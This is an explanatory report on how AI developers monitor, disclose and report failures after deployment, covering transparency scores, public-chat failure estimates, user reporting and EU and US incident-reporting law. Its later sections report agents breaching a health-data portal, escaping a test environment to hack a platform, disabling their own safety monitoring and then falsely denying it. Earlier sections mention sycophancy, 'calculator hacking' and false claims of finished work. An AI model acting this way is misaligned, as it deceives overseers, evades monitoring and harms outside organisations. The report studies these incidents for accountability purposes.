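The Foundation Model Transparency Index compares how much developers disclose. Researchers at Stanford and other universities give a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it makes public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported an average score of about 41, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. No newer edition appears to have come out by early December 2026.

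Three groups of questions concern what happens after release. These are the shares of points that some of the companies earned:

| | Usage data | Impact | Post-deployment monitoring |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average of all 13 companies | 25% | 29% | 43% |
| Writer | 100% | 86% | 86% |
| IBM | 80% | 86% | 100% |
| Anthropic | 60% | 29% | 57% |
| OpenAI | 20% | 14% | 71% |
| Google | 0% | 29% | 43% |
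| Meta | 0% | 14% | 29% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% |

"Impact" mostly means who uses the model and in which products. The seven questions on monitoring include whether the company pays people who find flaws, promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith, and discloses security incidents. None covers failure rates, so a company could earn all seven points without reporting how often its model is wrong.

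High scores for usage data can be similarly misleading. For some questions, a company earns the point if it explains that it lacks the information and names whoever has it. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, disclose that their customers tell them little about how the models are used. Writer's 100% therefore probably reflects its openness about missing data as well as the data it published. Wan and colleagues found that no company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its main model.

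Part of the fall from 58 to 41 reflects a real decline in openness, because some companies withdrew information they had once published. But the assessment also changed. The team replaced or changed 91 of the 100 questions, made some of them stricter, and scored several companies for the first time. Only seven companies submitted their own reports, compared with 14 the year before. OpenAI's 20% for usage data may now be out of date, because the team did most of its scoring before the ChatGPT study appeared in September 2025.

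### Choosing the measure, the sample and the date

A developer can mislead people by publishing only some of its accurate figures. Between June 2024 and June 2025, the share of ChatGPT messages that concerned work fell from 47% to 27%, while the number of work messages rose from 213 million to 716 million a day. A company seeking business customers could publish only the growth in work messages, and a critic could quote only the fall in their share. Chatterji and colleagues report both, which shows that work use grew quickly but other uses grew faster.

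Which messages are counted matters just as much. Chatterji and colleagues found that programming made up 4.2% of all ChatGPT messages, and they contrast this with an earlier finding that it made up 33% of work-related Claude conversations. If every programming message to ChatGPT were for work, programming would make up about 16% of its work messages, using the work share from June 2025. The gap between the two products could therefore be as small as twofold instead of eightfold. The remaining gap may come from differences between their users.

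A developer can also hide a short failure by choosing a long period. The flattering version of GPT-4o was in use for only about four days. If it tripled the rate of sycophantic answers and the old version then restored the normal rate, the average for a 30-day month would rise by

$$\frac{4 \times (3-1)}{30} \approx 27\%$$

A monthly report would make this look like a modest increase, and a report on the first week of the month would not show it. A one-week sample can also exaggerate a problem. For example, requests for tax advice would be far more common in the week of the April deadline than in a typical week, and the people seeking it would probably have different questions.

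The choice among measures is harder for readers to detect, because they usually don't know what else the company measured. Suppose a developer tracks 20 kinds of failure and none of the true rates has changed. If each has an independent 5% chance of appearing to improve by luck, the chance that at least one does is

$$1-0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

A developer that publishes only results that show improvement would have something to announce about two-thirds of the time, even if its model had not improved.

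Most companies publish little about how their systems fail. In theory, if readers assumed the worst about any company that published nothing, the safest company would publish to show that it was better than the rest, then the next safest would do the same, until only the worst stayed silent. But a company may also stay silent because it has not measured a failure, lacks access to the data, or worries that its figures will end up in a lawsuit. Silence about one kind of failure is therefore weak evidence that the failure is common. It is more suspicious when a company stops publishing a figure it used to publish.

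Readers can usually put more trust in figures that embarrass the company. OpenAI published its badly wrong forecast for "calculator hacking", which it would not invent to promote itself. Figures are also more trustworthy if the company chooses its measures before seeing the results, as OpenAI did with its forecasts for GPT-5.4. A regular schedule also helps. Signals covers every month since July 2024, so OpenAI can't easily leave out a month it dislikes.

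### What researchers get instead of the logs

Independent researchers could check whether developers publish selectively if they had access to users' conversations. Developers seldom provide them because of privacy, contracts with business customers and the risk that rivals would train their own models on the answers. So researchers rely on substitutes, each of which leaves out some users or kinds of use.

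One substitute is a dataset of chats that users have agreed to make public. The best known is WildChat, which contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish their de-identified chats. Anyone can read the conversations and check how a grader labelled them, which isn't possible with Anthropic's or OpenAI's usage reports. But people who know that strangers will read their chats probably ask fewer questions about their health or debts.

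Users can also donate conversations from their own accounts. A researcher could then follow a donor for a year and ask what happened after the chatbot gave its advice, so donations can lead to information about outcomes that the developer doesn't have. But donors are volunteers, and they may remove embarrassing chats before sharing the rest.

Supervised access, as in Anthropic's 2026 pilot, lets researchers study private conversations without taking copies. The data covers real and recent use, but the developer decides who gets access and which results can be released. Pratt and Tanjaya recommend that developers agree on procedures for academic access and create tools that let users consent to research. Researchers would also need legal protection, because testing a model for dangerous behaviour can break a company's terms of use.

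### How well public chats predict private failures

OpenAI has tested whether outsiders could estimate failure rates without private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) adapts the company's method of replaying old conversations with a new model, using public conversations from WildChat instead of private traffic. Five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, each wrote a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations, and a grader checked the replies for 19 kinds of failure, including hateful content and invented facts. The researchers then compared the failure rates with those from at least about 200,000 real conversations per model.

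For three of the models, the estimates were off by a factor of about three on average. If the true rate was 30 in 100,000, a typical estimate would be 10 or 90. About 95% of all estimates were within a factor of 11 of the true rate. This is a wide range, but the failures differed in frequency by a factor of up to 10,000, so the estimates were still accurate enough to distinguish rare failures from common ones. That is better than one might expect from chats that were two or three years old, about two-thirds of which contained no more than two user messages.

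An outsider using WildChat to compare how often two similar models fail could easily have put them in the wrong order. Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models for each kind of failure, once by their WildChat rates and once by their real rates. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57, where 1 would be perfect agreement. An outsider could still have used WildChat to find a new fault. It revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at roughly the rate seen in real use, although the people who wrote the original chats had never used that model.

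The method did much worse on six kinds of failure that the team associates with agents, such as lying about what a tool returned or falsely claiming to have finished work. The average error for these was about 37 times as large as for the others. Since nearly all estimates were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, the difference probably comes from a few very large errors. An outsider couldn't tell which estimates those were. The real rates also came from ChatGPT, where agents do a much smaller share of the work than in Codex, so estimates for coding agents could be even worse.

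Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When the team hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. For concealed uncertainty, where a model hides its doubts, the error roughly tripled, perhaps because the doubts appear only in the reasoning.

The test is good evidence that public chats can give a rough idea of how often a chatbot fails in ordinary conversation, but weaker evidence that an outside group could have done the same work. The models ran with the filters and other safety software that OpenAI uses in its live service, and a researcher who uses a model through the API may not be able to reproduce that setup. The comparison with real rates covered only OpenAI's models, so nobody knows whether the threefold error would hold for Claude or Gemini. Because WildChat is public, a developer could also train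 its models to do well on it, which would make the estimated failure rates too low.

Only the developer can measure the error, because only the developer has the real rates. Sheahan and Carroll recommend that developers check public datasets against their private data and that someone build newer datasets with long tasks and tools. A developer could make this comparison with every release and would need to publish only two rates for each kind of failure, one from the public chats and one from real use. Outsiders could then see how far to trust their own tests of that model, although they could not verify the rates from real use.

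### Reports from users

Researchers can collect reports of problems from people instead of sampling conversations. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a process in which people who use or are affected by a particular AI system submit reports about it. An administrator combines the reports over time to look for patterns, and certain patterns lead to action. The administrator could be the developer, a deployer such as a hospital, or an outside body such as a regulator or a charity.

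Their model is the US system for reporting possible side effects of vaccines. One report of heart inflammation after a vaccination proves very little, but an unusual number of reports gives officials a reason to investigate. Similarly, a hospital could collect the corrections doctors make to notes written by software. If it found that the software tends to make mistakes when patients have to take medicines on a schedule, it could warn its staff and the software's maker.

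This differs from existing methods in what it covers. Incident databases mostly collect news stories about many AI systems, so they contain little information about how any one system behaves. Companies that pay people to find flaws usually fix each flaw separately without looking for patterns. Anthropic's Clio looks for patterns, but in all conversations, including the great majority in which nobody thinks anything went wrong. Dai and colleagues know of no public system for AI in mainstream use that meets their definition.

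Some faults already come to light through social media. Users' posts helped alert OpenAI to GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, and the examples were funny or shocking enough to spread. Dai and colleagues point out that many serious faults are neither funny nor shocking. If a chatbot gave slightly wrong drug doses in one language, few people would notice and hardly anyone would share a screenshot.

Reports can't directly give a failure rate. Let $N$ be the number of relevant conversations, $p$ the share that go wrong and $r$ the chance that someone reports a failure. The expected number of reports is

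$$N \times p \times r$$

If a model failed in 1% of a million conversations about medicines, and people reported one in every 1,000 failures, the administrator would receive about ten reports. If the number of reports doubled the next month, people might have asked twice as many questions, the model might have failed twice as often, or readers might have learned from a newspaper article where to complain.

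The developer can rule out the first explanation because it knows $N$. Outsiders could roughly estimate $N$ from usage reports if those gave the number of conversations on each topic. An A/B test would help with the third explanation, because both groups of users would see the same newspaper article, but each report must record the model version. Users seldom know the version, so a report button inside the app could add it automatically.

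### What rivals tell each other

The limits on sharing conversations with researchers also apply to sharing them with rival developers. But developers can tell each other about attacks and failures without revealing the conversations. Suppose a developer bans a group that was using its model to write malware. The group could open an account with another company the same day. If the first developer passed on the group's internet addresses and methods, the second could look for both.

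The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by AI companies, is the main organisation through which developers share information with one another. Its members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. That March, the forum announced that they had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The exchange is private, so outsiders can't judge how much useful information the members share. Partnership on AI says that developers in general are sharing more information privately, and argues that this makes public reporting more important.

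Developers have better reasons to share information about threats than about their own systems' failures. All of them want to stop a malware group, and the company that reports it loses nothing, but rivals could use a company's failure rates in their advertising. Consistent with this, Partnership on AI found that companies voluntarily report some security incidents but often overlook broader harms to users and society.

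Developers can learn from the failures their rivals disclose. When OpenAI explained that rewarding thumbs-up ratings had probably helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, other developers could check their own training for the same problem. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran safety tests on each other's released models and published the results.

Public chats let a developer test rivals' models without their help. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. For the 11 models they could compare, the ranking was almost the same as one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented conversations. They concede that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using OpenAI's o3 as the judge instead hardly changed the ranking, but o3 could have the same bias. The match with Petri is more reassuring because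 Anthropic developed it, though both methods may mainly measure how good a model is in general.

### The antitrust worry

Competition law makes some companies cautious about such exchanges. US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit competition, and exchanging sensitive information can help them reach such an agreement without writing anything down. Suppose three developers regularly told each other their unreleased failure rates, planned prices and release dates. Each would know when the others had nothing better coming soon, and could then keep its prices high or delay an expensive repair. Customers would pay more for worse models, even if the exchanges had begun as a safety project.

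The usual reply to antitrust concerns is that safety information differs from commercial information. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies could share cybersecurity threat information without breaking antitrust law if they designed the exchange properly. They reasoned that such information is typically technical and unlikely to affect prices. The same argument applies well to a list of malicious internet addresses or a new way to get around a model's safeguards.

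It applies less well to failure rates, because answer quality is one of the main things developers compete on. Companies can reduce the risk by sharing past figures instead of plans, and by having an independent body collect the figures and return only totals. Each company should also decide for itself what to do with the information. Telling rivals that a feature has led to serious harm is much easier to defend than agreeing with them not to offer it.

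The most worrying agreement between developers would be one about what to keep from the public. Wan and colleagues found that all five Forum members they scored ranked in the middle for transparency, and that OpenAI and Anthropic got the same result on 85 of the 100 questions. They know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose. A simpler explanation is that each company wants to avoid a very low score but gains little from a very high one.

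Antitrust law is a weak reason for keeping failure rates from the public. A company that publishes last month's rates on its own hasn't agreed on anything with a competitor, and its customers can use the figures to choose a better product. Publication would also make the figures available to the many smaller developers outside the Forum.

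## Legal duties to monitor and to report incidents

Developers choose most of what they share with outsiders, but the law requires some of it through two kinds of duty. A continuous duty requires a company to keep collecting and studying data about its system, whether or not anything has gone wrong. An event-triggered duty requires a company to report certain kinds of harm to an authority, usually within days.

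The duty to report depends on the duty to monitor, because the time limit for reporting normally starts when the company becomes aware of the harm. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells the man who takes lithium that ibuprofen is safe for him, and he ends up in hospital. The developer's logs contain the bad answer but not the hospital stay. The time limit starts only if someone complains, or if a grader flags the answer and a person follows it up.

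### What counts as a serious incident

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

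The man's hospital stay would probably qualify, and so would a hiring tool's illegal rejection of women, although it injured nobody. If the man had checked with a pharmacist and not taken the ibuprofen, the bad answer would not count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the definition mainly covers harm that has occurred and leaves out near misses.

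California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced ("frontier") models, instead defines a "critical safety incident", which covers much rarer events:

- unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

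A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. One man's hospitalization falls far short of that threshold. But the last item on the list requires no harm, so California's law covers some near misses that EU rules do not. New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition.

| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: largest general-purpose models | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
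|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The developer, or the deployer if it can't reach the developer | The developer | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| To whom | A national authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | The AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services | State authorities |
| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
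| In force in December 2026? | Probably not in practice | Yes | Yes | No, from 1 January 2027 |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act's most detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for certain listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in some products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. The burst-pipe assistant probably isn't high-risk, because the list's insurance entry covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies.

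*Article 72* of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform for as long as the systems are in use. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and must let the developer judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The developer must also write a monitoring plan. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for these plans.

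The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor an AI system according to the developer's instructions and to stop using it if they have reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must report a serious incident immediately to the developer, and then to the authorities. This gives developers a legal way to get outcome data they usually lack. Deployers must also keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. Many developers delete their own copies after 30 days, so an investigator may have to rely on the deployer's.

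Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the developer must report a serious incident once it has established that the system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The report is due no later than 15 days after the developer or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of the law. The developer may submit an incomplete first report, which makes the short deadlines more realistic. The authority then has seven days to act.

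The developer must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could make the cause of an incident harder to find. This could conflict with the need to fix a fault quickly. OpenAI, for example, began withdrawing its sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days. A developer can satisfy both aims by notifying the authorities first and keeping an exact copy of the faulty version.

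Under Article 73, makers of medical devices have to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because other EU rules already cover injuries from devices. If a hospital's sepsis model missed a patient who then died, its maker would report the death under the device rules.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, delayed many of these duties. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the deployers' duties in Article 26 now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

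The amendment does not name Articles 72 and 73 among the postponed provisions. Read on their own, the two articles have applied since 2 August 2026, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology law, lists them as applicable from that date for some regulated products. But it is hard to see how they could bind anyone yet, because they cover only high-risk systems and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not yet apply.

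The amended Act applies to the developer and deployers of a high-risk system already on the market before the new dates only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring tool launched today therefore probably carries no duty to report incidents, and might never carry one if its design stayed the same. Products built on language models tend to change often, so many will lose this exemption. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

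### The largest general-purpose models

Developers of the largest general-purpose models must already track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. These duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the EU AI Act presumes if training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

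The Act does not set deadlines for these reports. The deadlines come from the Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the law. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories promise a first report within two to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. For a serious cybersecurity breach, the first report is due within five days. Signatories must also watch news stories, research papers and incident databases for problems with their models, and give users and other companies a clear way to report them.

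Since November 2025, developers have had an official form for reporting serious incidents. Using it does not count as admitting wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

The Code also has a measure on continuous monitoring. But Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that neither this measure nor Article 72 specifies how to analyse the data. A developer could arguably comply by collecting feedback, reading the news and running a reward programme for people who find flaws, without estimating a failure rate.

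### California, New York and the White House accord

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act is due to start a year later, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. An earlier version of the act tied incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

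Mengesha and colleagues note that the two state laws apply to only a few developers and don't require anyone to publish the reports. They found no AI-specific reporting requirement outside the EU and these two states as of May 2026. US federal rules on crashes and medical devices cover some AI products, but not general-purpose chatbots.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Neither deadline is for reporting incidents, though an auditor with good access might find incidents that a company had missed or withheld.

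### Which law covered OpenAI's agents?

According to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026, most of them from May or June. Three incidents show how much the duty to report depends on legal definitions.

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

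No AI law clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia. Australia's privacy law requires reports of serious data breaches, but the duty falls on the organisation that holds the data, which can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. SB 53 probably didn't apply either, since there were no reported injuries and the agent is not known to have deceived OpenAI. OpenAI has signed the EU's Code, so if the breach counted as serious, it might have had to send a report within five days, but to the EU's AI Office rather than the Australian government.

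If the portal had been in Germany, the case that OpenAI had a duty to report the breach would have been much stronger. EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right, so a breach of health records could be a serious incident even if nobody was hurt. If OpenAI knew about the breach in June, a first report in September would have been more than two months late under the Code. If OpenAI discovered it only in September, the report might have been on time, but its monitoring would have failed to catch the breach sooner.

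Another OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment in the summer and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Around the same time, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes an EU official saying that both companies had told the Commission before the incidents became public. The official did not say how soon after the break-ins the companies reported them.

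The EU AI Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, including about how they monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

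Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models on the market, not models in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* ("European Commission opens investigation into Anthropic and OpenAI") reports a Commission official's reply that the Act does not apply during testing but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market. This rule would suit continuous monitoring poorly, because a company can't go back and monitor a test after learning that the law applied to it. It works better for incident reports, which are due only after an incident.

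On 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). No harm was reported, so the EU's definition probably doesn't cover these cases.

California's law might cover this case, because it includes deceiving the developer to get around monitoring. But the denial came afterwards, so it's debatable whether the agent used deception to weaken the monitoring. The behaviour must also show materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does. If OpenAI decided that the case qualified, it would have 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services. OpenAI said the behaviour could be harmless over-persistence, but it had no satisfying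 explanation. A company that can't explain such behaviour can't easily rule out the risk, which is a good reason to report it anyway.

### Do reporting rules catch real harms?

The most direct attempt to answer this is *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026). The researchers started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news stories, and removed older incidents, scams, copyright disputes and other less relevant cases. This left 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026. They then used software to search the reports and accompanying data for signs that companies had done what the EU's AI Act and two other sets of rules require.

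Mumtaz and colleagues found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 describes in 77.1% of the incidents. They also found no evidence of a formal report in 82.9% of the cases where Article 73 seemed relevant. These figures are little help in judging whether the law works, because almost all the incidents happened before either article could have applied. News stories also seldom mention a company's internal monitoring or its confidential reports to an authority.

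Companies' own monitoring had detected only 24 of the 480 incidents. Of those 24, 87.5% showed full or partial compliance with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the rest. Some of this gap results from the study's method, which used the way an incident came to light as part of its test for compliance. Mumtaz and colleagues add that companies with good monitoring may be better run in general, and that the database probably misses problems that companies found and fixed privately.

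A study of cloud services for generative AI, which Sidhu and colleagues cite, suggests that the database misses many incidents. In that study, people reported 38.3% of incidents, and automatic monitors presumably caught most of the rest. The two studies count different things, and many of the cloud incidents were probably technical faults. Even so, a database built from news stories would mostly contain failures that monitoring did not catch in time.

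Even if reporting becomes routine, the number of reports will be a poor measure of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched the same database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching records for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 12 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because a few summarised large numbers of conversations. A law that requires a report for each incident also needs a rule for reporting patterns across many conversations, or authorities may hear about a single death but not about thousands of similar conversations.

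Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports under the AI Act go to different authorities, and that nobody has to combine or publish them. If three hospitals in three countries reported the same fault, each authority might see only an isolated case. But national authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident, so the Commission could look for patterns if it had the staff.

### What developers say they do

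Companies' own published policies could show whether they are prepared to meet these duties. Sidhu and colleagues read the public safety frameworks of 11 developers and recorded whether each practice was explicit, vague or missing:

| Practice | Explicit | Vague | Not mentioned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rewards for people who find flaws | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Monitoring of users | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Monitoring of outputs | 6 | 5 | 0 |
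| Channels for reporting problems | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Ways for staff to raise concerns | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Tracing or monitoring the model in other companies' products | 2 | 0 | 9 |

The last row is the most worrying for incident reporting, because many harms happen in products that the model's developer did not build. Only Microsoft and Nvidia explicitly addressed this. About half of the frameworks described a dedicated process for responding to incidents. OpenAI's framework mentioned a response plan but gave no details.

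The survey covers only what companies wrote in these documents. For example, it classes OpenAI's output monitoring as vague, although the company has published detailed test results for the grader that monitors its coding agents. A promise in a framework also doesn't prove that a company keeps it.

### Linking data on use and harm

Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, argued that governments lack basic information about how people use AI. With Bernardi, they later proposed that governments collect three kinds of data and link them:

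- *Model use*, such as how many requests each industry and region sends. The company that hosts the model usually has this.
- *Application use*, such as whether people use a product for therapy or for screening CVs, and which tools the model can call. The company that runs the application has this.
- *Incidents and impacts*, such as injuries, complaints and the number of accounts closed for misuse. These come from companies, the public and other observers.

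Suppose two CV-screening tools each receive 40 credible complaints of discrimination in a year. One has screened 4 million CVs and the other 200,000. The first has one complaint per 100,000 CVs and the second has 20, so an agency with limited staff should probably investigate the second tool first. The agency can see this difference only if it has both the number of complaints and the number of CVs screened.

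If both tools also ran on the same model, the agency could check whether the fault came from the model or from one company's software. A few models may end up screening applicants for a large share of employers. The same bias could then shut someone out of many jobs, and no single employer would notice.

Stein and colleagues suggest requesting a few figures first, checking whether they are useful and then deciding what else to request. Companies could provide some of them voluntarily, as payment firms do for Britain's statistics office. But voluntary data would come mainly from the most cooperative companies, so getting safety-critical information may require a law.

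### Objections to collecting the data

Reporting takes staff time, and small companies have little to spare. EU lawmakers gave this as a reason for the Digital Omnibus, saying that late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. This burden is a strong objection to requiring detailed reports from every firm that uses AI, but a much weaker one to asking a few large hosts for totals by industry, which they could probably calculate from their existing billing records.

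Surveillance is a bigger worry if governments collect conversations. Stein and colleagues include chat logs on their list, but only anonymised ones from users who have consented, and they acknowledge that this would bias the sample. Removing names does little to protect users, since published interviews have been traced back to the people interviewed, and a government can prosecute or deport people for what they tell a chatbot. Agencies can do most of this work with totals instead of conversations, as long as they leave out groups so small that their members could be identified.

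The data could also leak to rivals or attackers, though agencies can reduce this risk by collecting totals and delaying their publication. Stein and colleagues point out that misuse figures have the same weakness as published failure rates, because a company can report less misuse by looking for less of it. An agency would therefore need to ask how the company searches as well as what it finds.

The most serious objection is that agencies may not be able to use what they collect. Stein and colleagues accept that governments would have to hire or fund analysts. They also cite evidence that accident investigation boards have sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries. One plausible explanation is that data save lives only where someone has the money and authority to act on them. The AI Office showed some ability to use what it receives when it recognised that OpenAI's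 and Anthropic's first documents were inadequate, but it was still assessing their replies more than four months after the companies disclosed the break-ins.

A modest version of the proposal would need little new infrastructure. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the Commission's draft form for incidents with high-risk systems already includes fields for the product's number in an EU database and its software version. An agency could match each report to usage figures for that version if the law required anyone to supply them.
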